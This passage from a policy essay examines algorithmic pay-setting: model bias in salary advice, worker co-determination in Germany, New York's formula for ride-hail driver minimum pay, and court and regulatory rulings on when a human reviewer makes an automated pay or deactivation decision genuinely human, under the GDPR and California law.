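Few people describe themselves to a chatbot with a label like "Female Hispanic refugee". *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) instead added a salary question to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The average differences between groups were much smaller, at most just over $400. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries for women than for men, but both models in the study recommended lower salaries for non-white users than for white ones.

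In another test, *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had four models invent typical workers in 41 occupations. Three of the models generally gave men and women in the same occupation identical salaries, even though men's real pay was typically $7,592 higher in the 25 occupations with usable official figures.

So the result depends on the model, the question and how the person's identity appears in the text. Many of the tested models are also old or small by the standards of December 2026. An employer needs to test its own system rather than assume that it favours men, women or nobody.

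Software is easier to test for bias than managers are. An employer can submit the same résumé to a model a thousand times under different names and compare the pay figures. A manager would recognise the résumé the second time. If the model is biased, the employer still has to find a remedy, and instructing the model to be fair may not be enough.

### Do people want software to decide?

The non-partisan Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 US adults about AI in hiring in December 2022. Forty-seven per cent thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and 15 per cent thought it would be worse. But 71 per cent opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and only 7 per cent supported it. Evidently, quite a few people expect AI to be more even-handed but still do not want it to decide.

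That survey offers some support for the view that formulas are fairer, but very little for giving them final authority. It is an imperfect guide to attitudes about pay, because people may care more about human judgement when applying for a job than when waiting for an annual raise. It also took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before most people had used such a system. People who oppose letting AI make the final decision may not want a human to review every raise. Some people might accept an automatic figure if they could contest it, as Pannini and Benassi's call-centre interviews suggest.

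A person can distrust AI without distrusting rules. Someone who would hate to have a chatbot set their salary may be quite happy with a published seniority scale, where they can see that colleagues with the same length of service earn the same.

### Rules, software and supervision

The evidence does not support a general claim that software sets pay more fairly than managers. None of these studies had managers and software set pay for the same employees. Comparing their results directly would be misleading, since a $46 difference in an imaginary bonus has little in common with a 2 per cent difference in an estimated salary. The tests do show that using a language model instead of a manager can replace one bias with another.

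The narrower claim that a fixed rule is fairer than unchecked discretion is still defensible. ServiCo's managers gave unequal raises for equal ratings, and a rule could have prevented this. But the rule would have been only as fair as the ratings and rates it used, and ServiCo later reduced the gap by checking its managers instead. Employers therefore have good reason to end unchecked discretion, but they do not have to end all discretion.

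How strictly to limit overrides depends partly on whether they mostly correct mistakes or introduce them. Experiments on people correcting software are better evidence on this than ServiCo's records. In the meantime, an employer could let managers depart from the raise table if they give a written reason, and count the exceptions each year by sex and ethnicity. The employee who covered for a sick colleague could then get 5 per cent instead of 4, and the employer would notice if nearly all the exceptions went to men.

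## The view that workers and public bodies should share authority over pay

When an employer lets managers depart from the raise table and counts the exceptions each year, everyone with a say over pay is on the employer's side, and the employee whose raise is at stake takes no part. The employer writes the table, employs the managers, and has its own staff count the exceptions.

Some people want employers, workers and public bodies to share authority over pay because they think "human control" usually means control by the employer. A conscientious manager can divide a 3 per cent budget for pay rises fairly and overrule the software about who deserves what, but cannot increase the budget to 5 per cent. Nor can the manager usually stop the firm from scoring the sentiment of calls. Giving the manager the final say over the software therefore does not resolve disagreements between the employer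 and the staff.

### Bargaining before installation

Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining to cover the introduction and design of the software that manages people. They argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before installation have no real influence over it. By then the firm has usually paid for the software and decided what it should reward.

They also argue that privacy law is no substitute, because a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets. A call centre could collect agents' scores lawfully, explain them and correct every mistake, yet set the bonus threshold so high that only one agent in ten reaches it. The agents would have no obvious legal complaint. A union that bargained over the design could refuse the threshold or accept it in exchange for higher basic pay.

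The European Parliament proposes only consultation, after which an employer can go ahead even if workers object. ETUC reports that 77 per cent of European workers want their representatives involved in the design and use of workplace technology, though "involved" could mean either consultation or bargaining.

Unions have their own biases. If most members have been with the employer for years, they may prefer a formula that rewards long service, which would hurt the nurse who spent five years at home. Supporters can reply that union members can vote out their leaders but not the head of human resources.

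### What a German works council can block

German law gives employees a share of this authority, mostly through works councils rather than unions. Employees elect a works council to represent them, and any workplace with at least five employees can have one. The council's strongest right is co-determination. In *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for employers, Brenscheidt (2026) warns that this is "a veto right, not a consultation right".

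Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils co-determination over the principles of pay, new or changed pay methods, and bonus rates, including their cash value. In the English version published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, the section also covers technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". According to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), an overview by the law firm Covington, an employer needs an agreement before it puts any AI capable of monitoring into live use, and otherwise risks an injunction.

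If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, and its award takes the place of an agreement. The committee has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair, so an outsider may end up choosing how a company calculates its bonuses.

A works council could refuse a raise table that relies on a salary survey it considers misleading. It can also inspect the payroll to see what raises employees received. But it would not normally decide whether one employee gets a raise of 4 or 5 per cent, and it has little say over general wage levels, which unions often negotiate for whole sectors. Section 87 does not apply where legislation or a collective agreement settles the matter.

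IBM's German group has an agreement that covers salary recommendations. In *KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen*, a portrait for the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, Seibold and Grasy (2022) describe the group works council's binding framework. Management and the council both wanted people rather than AI to keep making the decisions. In its slides, the group works council (IBM, 2023) sorts AI recommendations into five levels of risk. Suggesting a book falls in the lowest two levels, and recommending a salary falls in the third or fourth. The council rules out the fifth level, which is automated decisions without any control. It also sits on an advisory AI ethics council with labour relations and data privacy staff.

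IBM's Japanese subsidiary, by contrast, refused to tell a union what data its "compensation advisor" used. The German council's legal powers are probably one reason for the difference. However, a risk level does not determine how large a raise a good rating should bring, and the manager who accepts or rejects the recommendation still works for IBM.

### An experiment in three German firms

There is little evidence on whether negotiation produces better systems. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports a laboratory experiment for the OECD with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The researchers altered a simulated algorithmic management system to affect productivity and job quality. In consultations, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

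Aloisi and De Stefano take this to show that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. That slightly overstates the result, which relies on the participants' own judgement of a simulated system. Milanez calls for further studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

The experiment's stated outcomes were productivity and job quality, not pay. Workers and employers can probably agree more easily on those subjects, since a less exhausting routine can help both, while an extra euro in wages costs the employer a euro. The experiment also tested consultation, which gives workers less influence than Aloisi and De Stefano want, although German works councils can negotiate knowing they can veto some of these systems.

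### New York's minimum for each trip

New York City gives part of the decision to a public body. Since February 2019 its Taxi and Limousine Commission has set a minimum payment for each trip that a driver makes for Uber or Lyft. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains the current formula:

*minimum = miles × (rate per mile ÷ share of distance with a passenger) + minutes × (rate per minute ÷ share of time with a passenger)*

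The divisions account for the time drivers spend working without a passenger, while they wait for an offer or drive to a pickup. In the commission's example, drivers have a passenger for half of their working time, so a trip worth $20 at the basic rates has to pay $40 to cover the other half.

The commission currently divides its basic rate for time by 53.3 per cent and its basic rate for distance by 68.5 per cent. The resulting minimum for an ordinary car has been $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute since 1 March 2026, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). A 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles must therefore pay at least $30.05, of which $9.62 is for distance and $20.43 is for time. At the basic rates, it would pay about $17.48.

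If the commission changed only the share of time, the minimum for this trip would change as follows:

| Share of working time with a passenger | Minimum per minute | Minimum for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | $0.726 | $31.40 |
| 53.3 per cent (current) | $0.681 | $30.05 |
| 58 per cent (used until July 2025) | $0.626 | $28.40 |

The shares are averages for all drivers. A driver who has a passenger for 53.3 per cent of an hour earns at least $21.78 for time, but one who has a passenger for only 40 per cent earns $16.34 at the same rate. Platforms can therefore still influence a driver's hourly pay by choosing who gets the next trip.

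The minimum limits individualised pay. If the two drivers who were offered $13.10 and $12.40 worked in New York, and the trip was 3 miles long and took 13 minutes, the minimum would be $12.70. The lower offer would be unlawful, and the gap could be at most $0.40. The platform could still use one driver's habit of accepting low offers to decide who got the extra $0.40.

### Arguing about the rate in public

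Many of the numbers in the formula are debatable, and the commission has to defend them at a public hearing. To estimate drivers' costs, it hired the economist James Parrott, who surveyed drivers and arrived at $0.871 a mile. Uber and Lyft objected that he had given old cars almost no resale value. The commission then estimated what such cars were worth and lowered the figure to $0.850. Drivers could read this exchange, which is unusual for a dispute about the inputs to pay software.

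Drivers can also dispute the figures. When the current shares took effect in August 2025, the minimum fell from $1.414 to $1.241 a mile and rose from $0.605 to $0.659 a minute, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates*. The mileage rate fell even though estimated costs had risen, because the commission had previously divided both rates by 58 per cent. In a comment on the commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), a driver named Wardak complained that many drivers were now earning less, despite the commission's promise of a 5 per cent increase.

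Wardak had a point. The commission's 5 per cent increase was for a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip compared with 2024. Compared with July 2025, the minimum for that trip rose by only about 1 per cent. The minimum fell for any trip that averaged more than about 19 miles an hour, and for a 15-mile, 30-minute trip it fell by nearly $1.

A single formula also treats different drivers alike. The commission estimated costs of $0.753 a mile for someone who owns a petrol car and $1.028 for someone who rents one, but both get the same minimum. And politicians influence who runs the formula. Mayor Zohran Mamdani nominated three worker advocates on 19 November 2026, according to *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). A later mayor could nominate people who sympathise with the companies.

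### Locking drivers out

The most serious objection to a public minimum is that companies can respond by giving people less work. New York's original rule accidentally encouraged this. If drivers had passengers for less than 53 per cent of their time in a calendar year, the commission would use the actual share the following year instead of 58 per cent, raising the minimum by more than 9 per cent. The commission hoped companies would avoid the increase by taking on fewer new drivers.

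Instead, the companies kept adding drivers and, in 2019 and 2024, locked some of them out of the apps. If 100 drivers are logged in and 50 have passengers, the share with passengers is 50 per cent. Locking out ten of the waiting drivers raises it to 55.6 per cent, although nobody has carried an extra passenger. Those ten drivers lose their chance of a trip, and the higher minimum never takes effect.

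The shares stopped adjusting automatically in 2025. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting their access to the app on a given day, and once a driver has logged in, it must normally keep the app open to them for 16 hours. Each breach carries a $500 fine. The companies complained that this interfered with their business, and the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission replied that the rule only requires them to give notice, not to give anyone access.

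This probably makes lockouts less attractive, but it also weakens the incentive to keep drivers busy. If new drivers reduced the share of time drivers spend with passengers to 45 per cent, average hourly pay for time would fall from $21.78 to $18.39 until the commission changed the rule. The last change took about seven months from publication to the new rates.

Lyft also predicted that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and leave drivers with less income. The commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing sufficient evidence for them. Drivers' median gross earnings ranged from roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week between February 2025 and January 2026. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) describes this as consistent with levels since 2021, with a modest recent increase. These figures give little support to predictions of collapse, but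 they do not suggest that the formula has greatly increased drivers' incomes, particularly because drivers must pay their expenses from these earnings.

New York has a separate minimum wage for delivery workers. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) describes a city report which found that this minimum had raised wages but had not solved unsafe conditions or account deactivations. A few months earlier, *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026) reported that large apps and intermediaries were getting round the minimum. Supporters of public formulas can fairly say that employers also evade ordinary minimum wages, and few people would abolish those for that reason. But a city that sets a price per trip will also have to regulate access to trips, and it may take years to catch up with each new way round the rules.

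### Letting drivers name a price

Workers could also have some authority individually. A driver can already refuse an offer of 12.40, but that power means little if the app hides part of the job. A 20-minute trip at that price pays 37.20 an hour before expenses, but only 21.26 if the driver must first drive 15 minutes to the pickup. Drivers need to see the pay, the distance to the pickup, the distance of the trip, the likely time and the destination, with enough time to read them before deciding.

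Workers must also be able to refuse without penalty. New York's rule falls short because it lets a company restrict a driver without notice for "excessive cancellation or non-acceptance of dispatches". Even if a company has no such policy, its software could send fewer trips to drivers who refuse often. A ban on penalties would have to cover this too, although drivers would struggle to prove it.

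Negotiators in France went further in an agreement signed on 19 December 2023, under which each platform would let self-employed drivers choose a minimum income per kilometre for the offers they prefer to receive. A driver who chose 1.50 euros would be asking for at least 12 euros for an 8-kilometre trip. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, two of the seven drivers' unions in the talks signed the agreement, but only one platform body did, and its main member is Uber.

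Letting each driver choose a minimum could backfire in two ways. Anyone who enters 1.20 euros has told the platform what they will accept, which is what Dubal fears platforms are trying to infer with software. The platform might also send most of its trips to drivers with low minimums, which would force the others to lower theirs. To prevent the first problem, the platform would have to fix the price of a trip before looking at anyone's minimum. The second is harder to prevent, and a common minimum would help more than individual ones. French drivers got a common minimum in January 2023, when an earlier agreement set it at 7.65 euros net per trip, according to CMS's *Dialogue social dans le secteur des VTC*. This was 27 per cent more than the lowest rate on the market.

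Common minimums raise questions of competition law, because self-employed drivers who agree on a price can look like competing businesses fixing prices. In France a special authority, ARPE, approves the agreements and can extend them to the whole sector, but the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, notes that ARPE may refuse if the harm to competition is excessive. In its opinion on the 2023 agreement, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025) recommended an impact study before approval. It did not consider the agreement anti-competitive in itself, but found that only Uber appeared able to implement it and could not be certain that it would improve drivers' conditions.

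There are three ways around this obstacle. A public body can set the minimum itself, as in New York, so drivers do not have to agree on anything. EU guidelines from 2022 also protect many collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone through platforms. Finally, workers can become employees, who are generally free to bargain over pay. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) reports that the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr took this route in a 2024 agreement with the union 3F. All its cleaners are employees, and Hilfr must explain and justify its algorithms' decisions, which workers can contest through Denmark's labour dispute system.

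The right to bargain does not guarantee a satisfactory result. French drivers protested again on 27 January 2026, and Lottiaux's parliamentary question *Mobilisation des chauffeurs de VTC* reports their complaints about falling incomes and ARPE's inaction.

### Who can bargain over a model?

Many workers have nobody to negotiate for them, and few unions have reached agreements on AI. In a survey of service-sector unions in 32 countries, summarised by Eurofound, only 20 per cent had a collective agreement that addressed AI, and 42 per cent were in some kind of discussion about it. In Spain, 110 of 1,773 collective agreements in 2023 regulated new technology of any sort. The OECD reports that German workers' representatives generally welcome the recent strengthening of works councils' rights but consider it insufficient, partly because the change helps only in firms that have a council.

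Public rules can protect people without a union. New York's minimum pay rate, for example, applies to every Uber and Lyft driver in the city. But such rules are less flexible than contracts, and a city could hardly write a separate bonus formula for each call centre.

Representatives who do get to negotiate may not understand what they are negotiating about. The OECD lists a lack of AI expertise, and of money to acquire it, among the main problems for German unions and employers' associations. Koehne (2023) reports that worker representatives at a workshop also complained that they had too little information about AI projects and that the effects were hard to predict. They disagreed about how well a works council needs to understand the technology.

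Workplace software can give employers more power even when they don't intend it to. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied a conventional workplace where managers did not set out to create a system of surveillance, but the software still centralised knowledge and left workers with less power. A works council in that position might have a veto but not know enough to decide when to use it.

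German law offers a partial remedy: when a works council has to assess AI, an outside expert is considered necessary and the employer pays. Workers can also collect evidence themselves. *GDPoweR* (Srnec, Cornet and Moreau Avila, 2025) looks at how platform workers in France can recover their personal data and use it to negotiate agreements and check whether companies keep to them.

Negotiators may not need to understand the whole model, however. A union could demand that two couriers get the same offer for the same delivery, or that nobody's bonus fall by more than 5 per cent in a month, and leave the engineers to work out how. It could check compliance using payslips and records of offers. If the company said its model was too complicated to guarantee either, the union could reject model-based pay and ask for a published rate.

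## What courts and regulators accept as a human decision

A union can reject model-based pay and ask for a published rate, but a worker without a union usually has to rely on legal rights. Several of the most useful rights apply only when no person really made the decision. Employers therefore have a reason to put a manager's name beside every raise, even if the manager only clicks "Submit". Courts and regulators have had to work out when a manager's involvement makes the decision a human one.

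Most of the cases come from ride-hailing, and more of them concern closed accounts than pay. Their reasoning is still useful for pay because the judges looked at what a company's staff did, not just whether it had any.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from any decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) lists a French law of 1978 among Article 22's predecessors.

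Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, companies cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If somebody routinely passes on the software's results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated.

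The guidance does not bind courts, though judges have drawn on it. It sets no minimum review time. A manager who submits forty pre-filled raises in six minutes has spent an average of nine seconds on each. Even a manager with full authority and years of experience can hardly have considered all the relevant data about forty people in that time.

The other condition is that the decision has a significant effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention, but neither concerns pay. Most judges would probably consider the loss of a 4 per cent raise significant. For the driver who was offered 12.40 instead of 13.10, the answer may depend on whether the judge looks at one trip or a year of trips.

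Even a significant, solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis at work, because employees who fear losing their jobs cannot easily refuse. A platform would more likely argue that it needs software to perform its contracts with drivers, since staff could not price every trip by hand.

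A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 can therefore permit automatic pay with later review, and does not require a person to set every wage. It also covers simple software. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that the analysis does not depend on whether the system is called artificial intelligence. A raise table that an administrator filled in by hand could come under Article 22 if its figures went straight to payroll.

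### Ola's deductions

The clearest early ruling on pay concerned Ola, a ride-hailing company with a Dutch subsidiary. Drivers in Britain who wanted to prove that they were Ola's employees asked the Amsterdam District Court to order the company to hand over their data and explain how its software managed them. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that Article 22 covers, so to get the explanation, the drivers had to show that Ola made such decisions.

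*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains the court's March 2021 decision on Ola's automated penalties. When Ola's system classified a ride as invalid, it imposed a financial penalty on the driver without human involvement. The court held that the penalty significantly affected drivers because it affected their rights under their agreement with Ola. It ordered the company to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could understand the deductions and check whether they were correct and lawful.

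Suppose the software had deducted 6 from a driver's pay because it calculated that the driver had abandoned a passenger. Ola would have had to explain, for instance, how the car's position and the length of the wait affected the decision, but it would not have had to hand over the program. The driver could then have replied that the passenger was waiting at a different entrance.

The same drivers lost their claims about Ola's earnings profiles, its detection of irregularities and its allocation of trips. The court accepted that these systems had some effect on drivers' behaviour but found that the drivers had not proved the effect was significant. In a parallel case, it reached the same conclusion about Uber's matching of drivers with passengers.

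This distinction is easier to defend in law than in economics. A deduction takes away money a driver has already earned, whereas no driver has a contractual right to the next trip. But a driver who gets poor trips all week could easily lose more than 6. A platform that wanted to avoid explaining itself could have stopped fining drivers and sent them worse work instead.

Gellert and colleagues believed that this was the first time any European court had recognised a right to an explanation of an automated decision under the GDPR. They had expected the provisions to have no effect in practice.

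### Uber's risk team in Kraków

In March 2021 the Amsterdam court also heard from drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. The effect on them was clearly serious, and the dispute was about whether the decision had been "solely" automated. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that staff on an "Operational Risk team" then decided. The drivers did not contest this, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, so the court found that people had made the decision.

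Gellert and colleagues called the case clear-cut because a team had made the decisions, but it became less clear when somebody asked what the team did.

Another order from the same court, in April 2021, is weak evidence of how much human work a decision needs to count as human, because Uber did not take part in the case. The court told Uber to reinstate six drivers, five British and one Dutch, because it had removed them by solely automated means. According to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*, Uber called the order a default judgment that was "automatic and not considered".

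The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the risk team in detail in its judgment of 4 April 2023, on an appeal by four drivers from the March case. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the procedure Uber put forward. Software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud. Two members of the risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud.

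The court was not satisfied, because Uber did not show that its staff had followed this procedure in a meaningful way. The procedure itself looks sound, and a careful employer might describe its pay reviews similarly. The staff worked in Kraków, far from the drivers, and TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. Nothing showed that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or numbers of drivers whom the team had spoken to after a first warning before deciding whether to remove them. Fountain Court, a set of London barristers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

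The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which the driver did not dispute, so the court thought it plausible that a person had really intervened. The court did not have to decide whether the interview was fair or the accusation true, because Article 22 concerns who takes a decision, not whether the decision is right.

The difference between these drivers is the most useful guidance for employers in the Amsterdam cases, because it shows that a conversation helped Uber where a written protocol did not. Many employers already hold such a conversation once a year, when a manager discusses an employee's performance and pay. A record of that meeting would be good evidence of a human decision if the manager can still change the 4 per cent afterwards, but not if payroll has already locked the figure and the manager is only announcing it.

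The court did not say that a reviewer must always speak to the worker. It listed what was missing from Uber's evidence, and a company might have filled those gaps in other ways, such as with case notes or figures on how often the team had disagreed with the software. Uber had to provide this evidence because only Uber had access to it.

The three successful drivers won the right to information. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

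### The appeal rulings on pay

On the same day in April 2023, the Court of Appeal ruled on two further cases about the ordinary running of the Uber and Ola apps. Uber's case included "upfront pricing", in which software calculates the price of a trip before it begins, and nobody claimed that a risk team in Kraków approved the fares. According to WageIndicator, the court had to decide whether such systems affected drivers significantly.

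The drivers largely won. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists calculating prices, assigning rides and rating drivers among the processes that the appeal court treated as automated decisions. In the 2021 judgments, only deductions had qualified. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*, Uber had to explain how it used drivers' personal data and profiling in its dynamic pay system.

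*Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a Dutch commentary by Metikoš (2023), reports that Uber and Ola had to name the factors in a decision and give their relative weight "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that secrecy might justify withholding some information, but not all of it.

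The driver who was offered 12.40 could use such an explanation to find out whether accepting low offers in the past had affected the price. The ruling would not by itself make the price unlawful, and Uber might still rely on the contract exception.

Metikoš objects to the judgments because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A worker therefore loses the right if a person takes the final decision, however much that person relied on the software. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation for a decision that was only partly automated. An office employee has as much reason as a driver to ask where a pay figure came from, but under the Dutch reading the employee loses the GDPR right to ask if a manager approves the figure.

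### When a score is already the decision

Eight months later the EU's Court of Justice made that escape harder. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends the result to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked Schufa to explain her score. Schufa replied that the lender had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency Schufa is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The German judges who referred the case had said that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Without this rule, Schufa could have sent applicants to the lender, and the lender could have replied that it did not know how Schufa had calculated the score. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 of the GDPR as banning such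 decisions in principle, whether or not the person complains.

Suppose a vendor's model recommends a 4 per cent raise for one employee and 1 per cent for another, both on salaries of 60,000, and their manager submits both figures. The software has evaluated each employee, the raises differ by 1,800 a year, and a raise arguably implements an existing employment contract. Whether the recommendation already counts as the decision depends mostly on how strongly the manager drew on it.

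A log might show that managers across the company left 588 of 600 recommended raises, or 98 per cent, unchanged. That could mean they were deferring to the software, but they would also accept nearly every recommendation if the recommendations were good. Decisions about employees whose managers knew something the software did not would be more revealing. If an employee who covered for a sick colleague got the recommended raise, and so did everyone else in a similar position, the managers were probably drawing strongly on the software.

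The comparison with Schufa is imperfect because Schufa calculates scores on its own account, whereas a pay vendor usually processes data on the employer's instructions. The employer would therefore have to answer for the recommendation. If the employer built the model itself, no second company is involved, so part of the court's reason for the rule no longer applies. Adams-Prassl thinks the judgment has, if anything, added to the confusion about what counts as solely automated. It gives no threshold for "strongly", so an employer whose managers change one raise in ten could not be sure whether they rely on the recommendations strongly enough for the rule to apply.

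If the rule does apply, an employer whose software recommends raises for office workers would need one of the three exceptions. It could hardly claim that automation is necessary for the contract, because managers have long set raises without software. A platform that prices thousands of trips an hour has a much better claim to that exception. The GDPR might therefore be stricter with a recommended raise that a manager can change than with a fare that no one at the platform ever sees.

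### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR penalty so far. The case began in 2020 with a complaint from a French human rights organisation, which eventually represented 171 drivers, and covered events from 2018 to 2022.

The Dutch authority objected to how Uber deactivated drivers' accounts rather than how it set pay. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, which worked with the Dutch one, describes temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. It cites the "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was significant because drivers with blocked accounts could not earn. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

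Uber disagrees with much of this. Sterling reports for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the company said its policies include human reviews and a way to dispute suspensions. Uber also said that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It called the fine disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover, less than half of the 4 per cent maximum.

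Uber has appealed, and the outcome is hard to predict. PPC Land cites an estimate that close to 40 per cent of the value of all announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge. For the permanent deactivations, the judges will first have to establish whether a person was involved. They may also have to decide whether the brief suspensions left people without income for long enough to have a significant effect. That decision would matter for pay, because software could also hold back a doubtful payment for three days until more data arrives.

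Even if the authority wins completely, the court may not decide how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found none. In 2025 the authority consulted on draft guidance on that question, which would require reviewers to have genuine power to overrule the software and to use it when a case calls for it. According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, drivers have filed a separate claim in Amsterdam that Article 22 also forbids the way Uber sets pay, and Uber rejects it.

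### Britain's new rule and Brussels' proposal

The drivers in the 2023 cases mostly worked in Britain, where a different rule now applies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. British employers no longer need to fit a solely automated decision into one of three exceptions, unless it relies on sensitive data such as health or union membership. They may let software make significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

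The Act also puts the regulators' test into law. A decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. That should help a British employee whose manager relied heavily on a model, though the remedy is weaker. The employee would gain a right to have a person review the decision, but could not object to the automation itself. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may change without a new Act.

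In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a more limited change to Article 22. It would turn the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land explains that a company could then decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision. For office raises, this would remove much of the argument about necessity. The proposal had not become law by late August 2026. A separate proposal from the same package has passed, but it amends the AI Act, not Article 22.

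Adams-Prassl would go further and replace the broad ban with rules for particular kinds of decision. Automating some decisions, such as dismissal, could remain banned. For others, workers could help shape the system in advance, challenge individual results and benefit from regular reviews of the whole system. He argues that research on human oversight does not support banning automated decisions outright and that a person's intervention can make matters worse.

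The Amsterdam judgments lend this some support. The judges could tell a symbolic review from a real one, but only after two rounds of litigation against a company that could not produce evidence. Few employees would go through that over a raise. A rule that named pay and specified the procedure would be easier to use, and the EU's Platform Work Directive already does this for platforms. But if specific rules replaced Article 22, workers they didn't cover, such as the call-centre employee with a sentiment score, could end up with less protection than they have now.

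### California's reviewer must corroborate

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on AI at work, including a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone (Associated Press, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The ban is in SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, and applies from 1 July 2027.

The *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026) by Wilson Turner Kosmo, a San Diego law firm, explains the bill that went to the governor. Under the bill, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the result. The reviewer can use evaluations, personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use the result if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate,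 incomplete or misleading.

This is more specific than anything in Article 22. The employee also gets a written notice that names a contact person and confirms that somebody corroborated the result. In a dispute, the employee only has to show that the employer used the software. The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam court also put the burden on the employer in practice, but under this law the employer knows in advance what evidence to keep. The penalty is $500 per violation, plus damages and legal costs, and a collective agreement with its own protections can waive the whole law.

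The corroboration rule has a weak point. An earlier version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final wording lets the reviewer corroborate the result with the same data that the software used. If a faulty clock records an employee as late on twelve mornings and the software recommends a warning, the reviewer can confirm the recommendation by counting the late mornings in the clock's records. A reviewer who asked the receptionist would learn that the employee had been on time.

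SB 947's human-review rule covers discipline and dismissal. A raise, however small, is neither, so SB 947 does not require anyone to corroborate it. If software cut an employee's bonus as punishment for lateness, the employee could argue that the cut was discipline. The employer would probably reply that lateness was part of the bonus formula.

SB 7, the bill vetoed in 2025, covered pay only in part. It counted wages and wage-setting as employment-related decisions, so employers would have had to tell workers when they used software to set pay. But it again required a person to review the software's result only for discipline, dismissal and deactivation. Newsom objected that the notice rules were unfocused and would burden businesses that used harmless tools. Legislators responded with a new bill that narrowed the notice rules and left out pay almost entirely. Neither bill would have required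 a manager to decide anyone's salary.

### California's privacy rules do cover pay

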